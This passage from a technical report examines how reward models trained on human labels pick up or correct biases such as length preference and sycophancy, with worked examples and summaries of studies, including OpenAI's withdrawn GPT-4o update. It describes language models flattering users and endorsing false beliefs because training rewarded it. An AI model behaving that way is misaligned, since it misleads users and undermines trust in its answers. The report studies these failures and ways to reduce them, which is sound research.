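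Chance is the simplest source of false types. Suppose each of 100 identical raters judges 25 pairs and has a 60% chance of picking the longer answer in each. In about one such dataset in six, the raters' observed rates will vary enough by luck that fitting a two-type model gives, for example, one type at 56% and another at 64%. Adding a type never worsens the best fit to the existing labels, so a better fit to those labels is no evidence that the type exists.

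The types a mixture model finds can also reflect differences in the topics raters were assigned. Suppose all raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time when the prompt asks for advice and 10% of the time when it asks for a fact. If one group of raters gets 80% advice prompts and the other gets 20%, the first group will pick the longer answer 74% of the time and the second 26%. With enough labels, a mixture model will fit two opposed types with high confidence. Assigning prompts at random prevents this. With existing data, the auditor can let the shared scores vary by topic before adding any types.

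If some raters click at random, a two-type model may assign them their own type, with scores that barely differ between answers. These raters are a real group in a sense, but they have no shared preferences to satisfy. Before interpreting a type, the auditor should check whether its members make the same choice when shown the same pair again, and whether its scores clearly favor some answers over others. A type with the same preferences as the main one, only weaker, may consist of hurried raters.

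The language model that wrote the answers can also create apparent types of rater. In PRISM, raters compare answers from different language models in the first round of each conversation, and all later answers come from the model they chose. A rater who chose a wordy model then compares wordy answers, while someone else compares short ones. Their later labels cover different ranges of length, so their estimated preferences may differ even if their tastes don't. Fang and colleagues note that the standard analysis assumes that the choice of which items to compare doesn't depend on how good they are, but in PRISM it does.

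The opposite failure is missing real differences among raters because the answers they compare are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. GPT-4o relabelled the PRISM conversations, always choosing the answer closer to a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones. The researchers fine-tuned language models on these labels and had GPT-4o compare the fine-tuned models with the originals. With ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models won about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately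 varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time.

In this experiment, one consistent judge produced every label. If training can't recover even a single planted preference, a mixture model is unlikely to separate several groups that differ on the same question. So a null result from PRISM may mean only that raters had few chances to express their differences. This explanation is less plausible for a null result on values in Community Alignment, which used deliberately varied answers. It is no less plausible there for features such as flattery, which the dataset's creators didn't set out to vary.

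### Checking the types

The basic check is whether the model can predict labels it hasn't seen. For raters already in the data, the auditor should hold out whole prompts instead of individual pairs. Otherwise the same answer can appear in both the training and the test data, and the model can do well by memorizing which answer usually wins. For new raters, the auditor fixes the types, uses perhaps 20 labels per person to estimate that person's type, and predicts that person's remaining labels. If the types work only for the original raters, they probably reflect noise in those raters' labels.

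A model with several rater types should be compared with a one-type model that has the same data, features and tuning. LoRe's released code, for example, stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the winner from the punctuation, and accuracy reached about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. The punctuation clue was the same for every rater, so a one-type model could have used it just as well, and the comparison would have shown that the rater weights weren't responsible for the high accuracy.

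Accuracy alone can miss differences in how strongly raters hold the same preference. Suppose half the raters choose the longer answer 75% of the time and half choose it 55% of the time. A one-type model and a perfect two-type model are equally accurate, because both predict the longer answer for everyone. But the two-type model gives better probabilities, which lowers the average log loss from 0.647 to 0.625. An auditor should report both measures, because a difference in strength may matter less for the remedy than a difference in direction.

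Using another rater's weights is a stricter test of whether the weights are personal. The auditor predicts each rater's held-out choices twice, once with the rater's own weights and once with those of another rater chosen at random. Both predictions come from equally complex models, so any difference in accuracy comes from matching the weights to the right person. On the artificial raters of Eldagla and colleagues, a rater's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's, while on PRISM and Community Alignment the difference was about zero. Choosing the other rater from people with similar prompts also helps the auditor avoid mistaking weights that track topic for personal ones.

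If these checks find nothing, the auditor still needs to know whether the method could have found a real difference. A planted-signal check adds a known difference to the data and repeats the fit. Eldagla and colleagues divided PRISM raters into two groups and planted opposite preferences in the real data. With 15 pairs per rater, accuracy was 54% before planting and 83% after, and the model matched 99% of raters to the right group. This shows that PRISM has enough labels per rater to reveal a strong split. But the weakest preference they planted was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, so the check doesn't show whether the method would find a mild split.

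It is better to plant differences of several sizes. For length, an auditor could choose half the raters at random and set a random 20% of their labels to favour the shorter answer. If everyone originally chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the altered group's rate falls to 48%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Setting 10% of the labels gives a difference of 6 points. The auditor should also shuffle rater identities within each pair and confirm that the fit then finds no types. If the method detects the 12-point difference but misses the 6-point one, finding no types in the original labels makes it unlikely that the raters form two equal groups that differ by 12 points or more, but smaller differences remain possible.

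## When real differences are treated as model bias

An auditor who misses a real difference between raters will probably mistake the reward model's lean for bias and try to remove it. Each common fix assumes something about what raters want. If that assumption is false, the fix removes a preference that some or all raters hold.

### The main repairs

| Repair | What the developer does | What it assumes |
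|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Discards training pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often | Any overall lean towards length is an error |
| Separate score heads | Trains one output to track length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then discards the length output | Nothing raters value goes with length |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Adds rewritten pairs that isolate the feature or show it losing | Raters would agree with the labels on the new pairs |
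| Response-conditioned training | Teaches the reward model to score the same answer differently under different length instructions | Users say what length they want |
| Length penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount per word | Every extra word is overpaid by the same amount |
| Fitted correction | Subtracts the average score of answers of similar length | Long and short answers are equally good on average |
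| Removing an internal direction | Deletes the part of the reward model's internal representation that separates answers with and without the feature | That part contains only the bias |

Balancing the data by randomly discarding comparisons that the longer answer won reduces the odds in favour of length by the same factor on every kind of prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for an explanation and half for a fact, and raters choose the longer answer 80% of the time for explanations and 40% for facts, or 60% overall. Discarding a random third of those wins brings the overall rate to 50% and multiplies the odds in favour of length by 2/3 on both kinds of prompt. The rate falls to 73% for explanations and 31% for facts. The reward model can still learn that explanations should be longer, but it now undervalues length on both kinds of prompt.

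Fitted corrections don't require retraining the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. This raised results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 across 33 models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve because scores don't necessarily rise linearly with length.

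Subtracting the average score for answers of the same length assumes that the whole difference between those averages is bias. Suppose 300-word answers score 2.0 on average and 100-word answers score 1.0. After the correction, a long answer that scored 2.3 gets 0.3 and a short one that scored 1.4 gets 0.4, so the short one now wins. But if long answers really are 0.4 points better on average, only 0.6 of the 1.0-point difference is bias. Subtracting 0.6 from the long answer's score leaves 1.7, so it should still beat the short answer's 1.4.

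Counterfactual augmentation can target padding more precisely. Kim, Oh and Lee (*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, 2026) create pairs with the same meaning at different lengths, and pairs with different content at about the same length. They assume that any preference between two answers of equal length reflects content. A preference for more detail can remain after this correction, since extra detail changes the content.

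Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of controlled pairs, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

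Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For both features, the earlier comparison with people had given good evidence of model-added bias. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, so there was little bias to correct there. With 100 pairs per feature, the rises could be due to chance, but overcorrection is plausible because the response with the feature is always the rejected one in the rewritten examples.

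**Response-conditioned training** treats length as something a user can ask for. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* that ordinary reward models did no better than chance at picking the answer that met a stated word limit. Their method keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. If the chosen answer has 120 words, the reward model learns to score it higher for the plain question than for the same question with a 50-word limit. If the rejected answer has 40 words, the model learns to score it higher with the limit than without. Each comparison uses the same answer twice, so the answer's length alone can't explain the label. But these labels come from a rule and don't show what length raters want when the user hasn't specified one.

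Removing an internal direction from a reward model worked for some biases but not others. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction. Similar edits reduced the penalty on hedging while preserving some of the useful information it carries. After these edits, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those it had ranked incorrectly. The method did not work for flattery, probably because no single direction represents it well.

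### When raters wanted the longer answer

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the finding, mentioned at the start of the report, that length repairs more than doubled failures on some prompts. The paper compared balancing and ODIN on WebGPT. ODIN is a 2024 method with separate heads for length and quality. The paper also tested its own adaptive method, which keeps the length score and adds a third head that uses the prompt to set how much length should count.

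| | No repair | Balancing | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human labels | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Failures where raters chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Failures where raters chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average answer length after reinforcement learning | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Wins and losses against the unrepaired version | – | 25%, 45% | 28%, 31% | 37%, 28% |

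Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the second row "length-sensitive", but they sorted pairs by which answer won, without checking whether the prompt called for detail. A rater may have chosen the longer answer because it was correct. Any reward model that relies less on length will tend to fail more often on these pairs and less on the rest, so the doubling partly results from how they defined the groups.

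The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence. If the lean had come entirely from the reward model, removing it should have brought the predictions closer to raters' choices. Both standard repairs moved them further away, which suggests that at least some of the lean was in the raters' labels. This doesn't show that the lean should be kept, since raters may have been rewarding padding.

Language models' answers after reinforcement learning suggest the same thing. Balancing made them shorter than the model's answers before reinforcement learning, which had an average length of 198, and they lost to the unrepaired version's answers more often than they won. But GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges, including GPT-4o, differed most from people on length and vagueness.

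The adaptive method is promising, but in four further tests on other datasets and base models, it was slightly less accurate than the unrepaired reward model in three, though it outperformed balancing and ODIN in all four. Using the prompt helps the method handle differences between prompts, but not cases where two raters want different answers to the same prompt.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

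A length penalty changes the relative value of everything else that affects the score. Suppose adding 100 words of detail raises the score by 3 points and deleting a ten-word admission of doubt raises it by 1. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 words, adding the detail lowers the score by 1 point and deleting the admission raises it by 1.4. The penalty increases the language model's reward for sounding certain, although nobody changed how the reward model scores certainty.

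*Reward Bias Substitution* reports this pattern in real training. The researchers trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a leading reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
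| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the average length would have thought the penalty worked. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because the shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed to find the right fact.

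The choice of reward model matters too. Fein and colleagues had found that this same reward model already penalised padding on school mathematics problems. A developer who assumes that every reward model favours length could easily make this mistake in a real system.

A length penalty could also reward flattery. Among 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controls for model and prompt. In the training run, however, the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave way to users.

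*Reward Bias Substitution* also retests the fitted correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher after the correction. A correction fitted across prompts can therefore remove the average length bias and still leave a bias between answers to the same prompt.

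The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or removes too much, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer. This is because the same reward model can push two different starting models towards different kinds of answers, which the test set may not contain. None of the 30 published repairs the paper surveys came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. Ruling them out requires using the repaired reward model to select answers or train a model, then measuring the quality of the resulting answers along with features the repair didn't target.

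### One score for raters who want different things

For the two camps described earlier, balancing the labels makes the reward model give the longer and shorter answers the same score, even though every rater cares about length. Leaving the labels alone gives the longer answer a higher score, which matches only the majority's preference.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study reward models that give each answer a single score when the labels depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. They prove that when the training data includes every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives.

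Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. In their illustration, 80% of users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose, to put invented numbers on the stakes, that reading about the grant costs each of these students 1 unit of benefit and gives each low-income student 20. The average effect of mentioning it is

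0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

The answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 points lower (ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39). If the language model starts out mentioning the grant in half of its answers, reinforcement learning that weights each answer by exp(score) reduces this to 20%. Optimising three times as hard, with weights of exp(3 × score), reduces it to 1.5%. Best-of-N selection picks an answer that omits the grant whenever the N samples include one.

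The labels would be the same if the grant gave low-income students only 2 units. The average effect would then be −0.4, and leaving the grant out would be better by that measure. Collecting more of these labels won't show which case is real.

A Borda count doesn't always put the majority's first choice on top. Suppose 60% of raters rank a long answer first, a medium one second and a short one third, while 40% rank them medium, short, long. The long answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count, the average of its win rates, is 0.6. The medium answer gets 40% against the long one and 100% against the short one, so its count is 0.7 and it comes first. Without the short answer in the data, the long one would come first, so the ranking depends on which answers the developer collected. Raters can also manipulate the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely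 ranked the medium answer last, the long answer would win.

Averaging is harmless when the hidden context is only noise that affects every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for most ordinary kinds of noise, the reward model then ranks answers by their true average value. So it matters whether annotators disagree because their responses are unstable or because there are stable differences between them.

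They also tested a case in which raters had followed different instructions. Half of the HH-RLHF labels reward helpfulness and half reward avoiding harm, but the reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harm-avoidance labels. Predicting a range of scores for each answer and judging it by the low end reduced the 25% to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness was about 2 points lower than with the ordinary combined model. The method suits cases where one group's objection should count heavily. It wouldn't reliably protect the low-income students, because their labels don't record how much they stand to lose.

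Forced choices can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For example, "1957" and "1963" are both defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, since the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard other answers that most judges found acceptable.

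That percentage is weaker evidence of several valid viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgment were random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved answers. The study does show that people can reject an answer in a forced choice and still find it acceptable. An auditor could check for this with little extra work by adding an acceptability question to a sample of pairs.

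### Language-model judges on divided prompts

When annotators disagree about a prompt, a developer may decide that the model should refuse or ask what the user meant, but automatic evaluation can penalise this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined potentially harmful prompts on which human raters disagreed. When one answer complied and the other refused, a language-model judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When both answers refused, the judge favoured refusals that suggested a solution or professional help over plain statements that the model couldn't comply.

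Answers to underspecified prompts scored an average of 8.48 out of 10 when they covered several readings and 6.94 when they asked for clarification. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency among the 50 WildBench prompts that their reward model had ranked as most divisive. When some answers complied and others refused, the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. An answer that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

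These results show a consistent preference, but they cover only six cases and don't establish that the judge was wrong each time. People may also prefer an answer that covers several readings, since it saves them a reply. Showing that the judge is biased would require knowing what share of people preferred each response. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. A developer who wants the model to ask questions should also test that behaviour separately, or the benchmark will create pressure to train the model out of it.

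### Signs that a repair has removed too much

One sign that a repair has gone too far is a drop in the reward model's accuracy on prompts where raters clearly wanted the feature. For example, if raters choose the longer explanation 80% of the time and the repaired model predicts 55%, the repair has probably overcorrected. The developer should sort prompts by what they ask for before looking at the votes, which avoids the problem with the "length-sensitive" pairs.

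Measuring accuracy separately for each rater can reveal losses that are hard to see in the average. In the population with two camps, a reward model that always favours length matches every choice by the 60% who want long answers and none by the other 40%. A repaired model that ignores length matches about half of each rater's choices. Overall accuracy falls by only 10 points, from 60% to 50%, but it falls by 50 points for the larger camp and rises by 50 for the smaller.

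Developers should also vary the strength of the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends applying only a fraction of it, training or selecting answers with the adjusted reward, and checking their quality. If half the correction produces better answers than none, but the full correction produces worse ones, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes answers worse, the feature probably carried useful information about quality. The quality measure has to be independent of the reward model, and developers should also track confidence, flattery and correctness, preferably with two different starting models.

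When raters do want the feature, the developer can often let the user decide. A setting for short or detailed answers works for both groups, and response-conditioned training helps the reward model account for it. If the prompt is ambiguous, the language model can reply with a question such as "Do you want a quick recommendation, or the factors to consider?" Questions take up the user's time, so they are best kept for prompts where raters firmly disagree and a wrong guess would cause significant problems. For disagreements over length, a short answer with an offer to expand is usually enough.

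The assistant doesn't need to ask about income before mentioning the Pell Grant. It could explain who qualifies in one sentence, which would take high-income students a few seconds to read and let low-income students know what to look up.

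## When a shared or model-made bias is treated as disagreement

A developer can also make the reverse mistake of treating a bias as a difference in taste when the reward model added it or nearly all raters share it. The developer would then naturally leave the bias alone, or give each user what that user's own labels favour. Leaving it alone lets training amplify it, and personalising the model this way gives every user the same bias.

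Suppose every rater has a 65% chance of choosing the flattering answer in each pair and labels 20 pairs. By chance, about 12% of raters will choose it 10 or fewer times, and about 4% will choose it 17 or more times. To a developer who fits a separate reward model to each rater, this variation looks like a difference in tastes. Suppose the language model initially flatters in 20% of its answers and the developer trains it with β = 2. A reward model that matched the shared 65% preference would raise that share to 46%, while one fitted to a rater who happened to choose flattery 17 times would raise it to 89%. Shrinking the estimates towards the average removes the chance variation, but every rater's model would still flatter in 46% of its answers, more than double the starting rate.

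A bias added by the reward model spreads in much the same way. Personalised reward models usually adjust one shared model slightly for each user. With so few labels per person, the adjustment is too small to cancel an error in the shared model.

### When training increases agreement with a false belief

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training makes flattery more common. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and they let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Idealised reinforcement learning gives each answer a weight of exp(β × score). The change in the share of endorsing answers is then

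change = covariance of A and exp(β × score) / average of exp(β × score)

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's answers. The covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of endorsing answers before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting answers. Endorsement therefore becomes more common exactly when endorsing answers have the higher average weight.

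Suppose a user thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the starting model has only two answers. It agrees with the user 30% of the time, which scores 0.5, and corrects the user 70% of the time, which scores 0. At β = 2 the weights are 2.72 and 1, and their average is 1.52. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36, so the share of answers that agree rises by 0.36/1.52, or 24 percentage points, to 54%.

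When β is small, exp(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, and the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the gap in average score. At β = 0.1 that is 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.5, or about one percentage point. In this case an auditor needs only the average scores of the two kinds of answer. For an ideal reward model that fits the raters' choices, the gap has the same sign as the mixed-pair bias statistic described earlier. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p). If the starting model agreed with the user only 0.1% of the time, β = 2 would raise that to 0.3%.

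Average scores can mispredict which answers stronger optimisation will favour. Suppose answers that agree with the user always score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually clear, score 4. Corrections average only 0.4, so light training (β = 0.2) raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 32%. Stronger training (β = 1) favours the unusually clear corrections so heavily that it cuts that share from 30% to 15%. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could cause the opposite reversal, so an auditor should repeat the calculation at the strength the developer plans to use.

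Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with the user by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

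The experiment does not show where the gap comes from. Nobody collected human votes on the scored answers. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, but the result behind this view assumes a reward model with unlimited data that can reproduce raters' choices exactly. That assumption rules out bias added by the model. They also acknowledge that the instructions for writing the two kinds of answer may have produced different styles, such as a more encouraging tone, and that the reward models may have responded to the style.

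### The smallest penalty that prevents the increase

The theory also leads to a repair. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

This keeps the share of endorsing answers the same as before training. In the two-answer example, λ is ½ × ln(2.72) = 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap in scores. In the example with the rare excellent correction, λ is 0.42 at β = 0.2 and zero at β = 1, where training already reduces agreement.

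Shapira and colleagues prove that the model trained with this penalty is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all language models that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model does. They define closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that endorsed the false belief 30% of the time before training will still do so afterwards.

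They did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced flattery under best-of-N selection. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of work, so they suggest one value for all prompts with false beliefs. The developer also needs a way to detect endorsement, and a language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse beliefs by implication. Someone must also decide which beliefs are false, which is feasible for a claim about muscle and fat but much harder for a user's account of a quarrel.

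### Personalised training with real and simulated users

Most studies of personalisation use simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, instead brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset two years before. Each participant talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which, on four kinds of topic. All but some of the prompted versions used the same small Llama model:

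| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model | Weekly price users would pay, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with each user's own labels | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled labels | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a profile of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

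The personalised model learned ten artificial tokens for each user, which it read before the prompt. It beat the model trained on pooled labels by only about 1.5 rating points, and the two did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation. Pooled labels therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. This suggests that raters share much of what the training captured. However, Kirk and colleagues point out that returning participants may have raised the same topics as before. If so, the pooled model could have learned to suit them from their prompts.

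Both fine-tuned models wrote longer first replies than the unmodified model, averaging about 355 characters compared with 306. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen. After adjusting for length, the personalised model still had a significant advantage over the unmodified model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage.

An automated grader also scored the replies from 1 to 10 for several traits. Fine-tuning raised flattery by 0.50 points, behaving like a friend by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of flattery was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. Multiplying these figures suggests that flattery accounts for about 1 of the 7 points separating the fine-tuned models from the other two, and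 specificity for about 2. This rough calculation relies on correlations. It also averages over users and over both fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether most participants liked flattery or whether personalising the model added to it.

Kirk and colleagues ran the same experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics and written preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same order overall as people did, but they were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when shown that person's real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given in one sitting, agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

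Simulated users rewarded flattery about as much as people did, but flattery developed differently in their conversations. In real conversations, a more flattering turn by the user predicted a more flattering reply, and a more flattering reply predicted a more flattering turn by the user. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model's next reply became slightly less so. Simulated users also flattered the model far more than real ones did (3.4 against 1.2 on the grader's scale). A developer who tests a personalised model only on simulated users could therefore miss the mutual escalation. Position also affected the rankings. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%, so a researcher who didn't randomise the order could mistake position bias for a preference between models.

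### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. It promised training against sycophancy, but also more personalisation, because "a single default can't capture every preference". A choice of personalities makes sense if users differ over tone, but it doesn't address the cause if most users favour flattery in their feedback or the reward model overvalues it.

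OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change in weights alone can have this effect, even if nobody's preferences change and neither signal becomes less accurate. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.3). With equal weights, it scores 0.25 points higher.

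Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

In its early assessment, OpenAI didn't estimate how much each change contributed. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It gave no figures showing how many users rewarded flattery or whether the reward signal exaggerated users' preferences. Users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also differ from those who don't. To separate these causes, the company could retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and compare the reward signal with individual votes on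 controlled pairs of answers.

### A reward model with the sign fixed in advance

Labels can reward flattery even when the instructions to the labeller discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control*, a September 2026 paper, describes a reward model that adds up points for named behaviours and is fitted to labels from language models. Claude turned Anthropic's published constitution for its models into 329 grading items, of which the researchers used 89. Three open language models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each scored a set of answers on these items and ranked the answers by how well they followed the constitution. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

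All three models had the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy, so Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy is better explained as a failure to apply the constitution than as a difference in values. A developer who treated the models as raters with different values might keep Gemma's preference as one legitimate view. The comparison is imperfect because each model also did its own scoring and judged mostly its own answers.

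For the sycophancy item, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer, and checks whether the verdict has changed. If the model praises a poem whether or not the user says they like it, the praise isn't sycophantic and isn't penalised. A separate item covers the opposite fault, in which the model shifts its verdict away from the user's opinion to appear independent.

To test a correction, the researchers subtracted points for both faults, chose the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. They then measured how much a model's rating of a text differed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Larger penalties substantially reduced this difference in all three models. The training texts were poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for arguments.

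A more general precaution is to constrain the signs of the weights. In the penalty experiments, the version of the reward model that can't give an undesirable behaviour positive weight produced much the same results. But the behaviour can still have a weight of zero, which doesn't penalise it, and flattery could still earn points through another item that often occurs with it, such as warmth.

*From Constitutions to Control* also reports a test with labels deliberately biased towards gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the language models trained with them. The versions built from grading items passed on little of it, with or without sign constraints, because no item recorded which gender an answer favoured. Both results come from choosing among prepared answers. Reinforcement learning searches more widely and might find behaviours that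 none of the items cover.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) distil a finished reward model into a set of readable criteria. A developer could use this approach to check whether an existing reward model unintentionally rewards flattery before deciding whether users want it.

### Whether to follow a sincere preference for flattery

Suppose most raters do consistently prefer the flattering answer. One view is that adults are entitled to choose a supportive assistant, as they choose supportive friends, and that developers who override them are imposing their own taste. The other view is that raters would reject flattery if they saw what it did to them, so following their ratings doesn't respect what they want.

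The best evidence for the first view comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people discuss a personal situation with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. The affirming AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to mention feeling understood and finding the conversation easy, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice. The preference lasted in a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, who kept rating the affirming AI as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. It isn't universal, though, since 45% of people in the first study chose another style.

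The three-week study also gives the second view some support. Participants with the affirming AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility. The harm to users in this study was small, and many might accept it in exchange for feeling understood. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are more worrying, because users became less willing to repair a conflict with someone who had no say in how the AI behaved.

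Much of the dispute is about whether people want warmth or endorsement. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement affected participants' judgements of their conflicts, but a friendlier style did not. A developer may therefore be able to keep the warmth and remove the unwarranted agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how users rate different mixtures of the two. They assigned about 400 people to versions of one model, which they used either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails.

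| Version | Accuracy after a simulated user argued for a wrong answer | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
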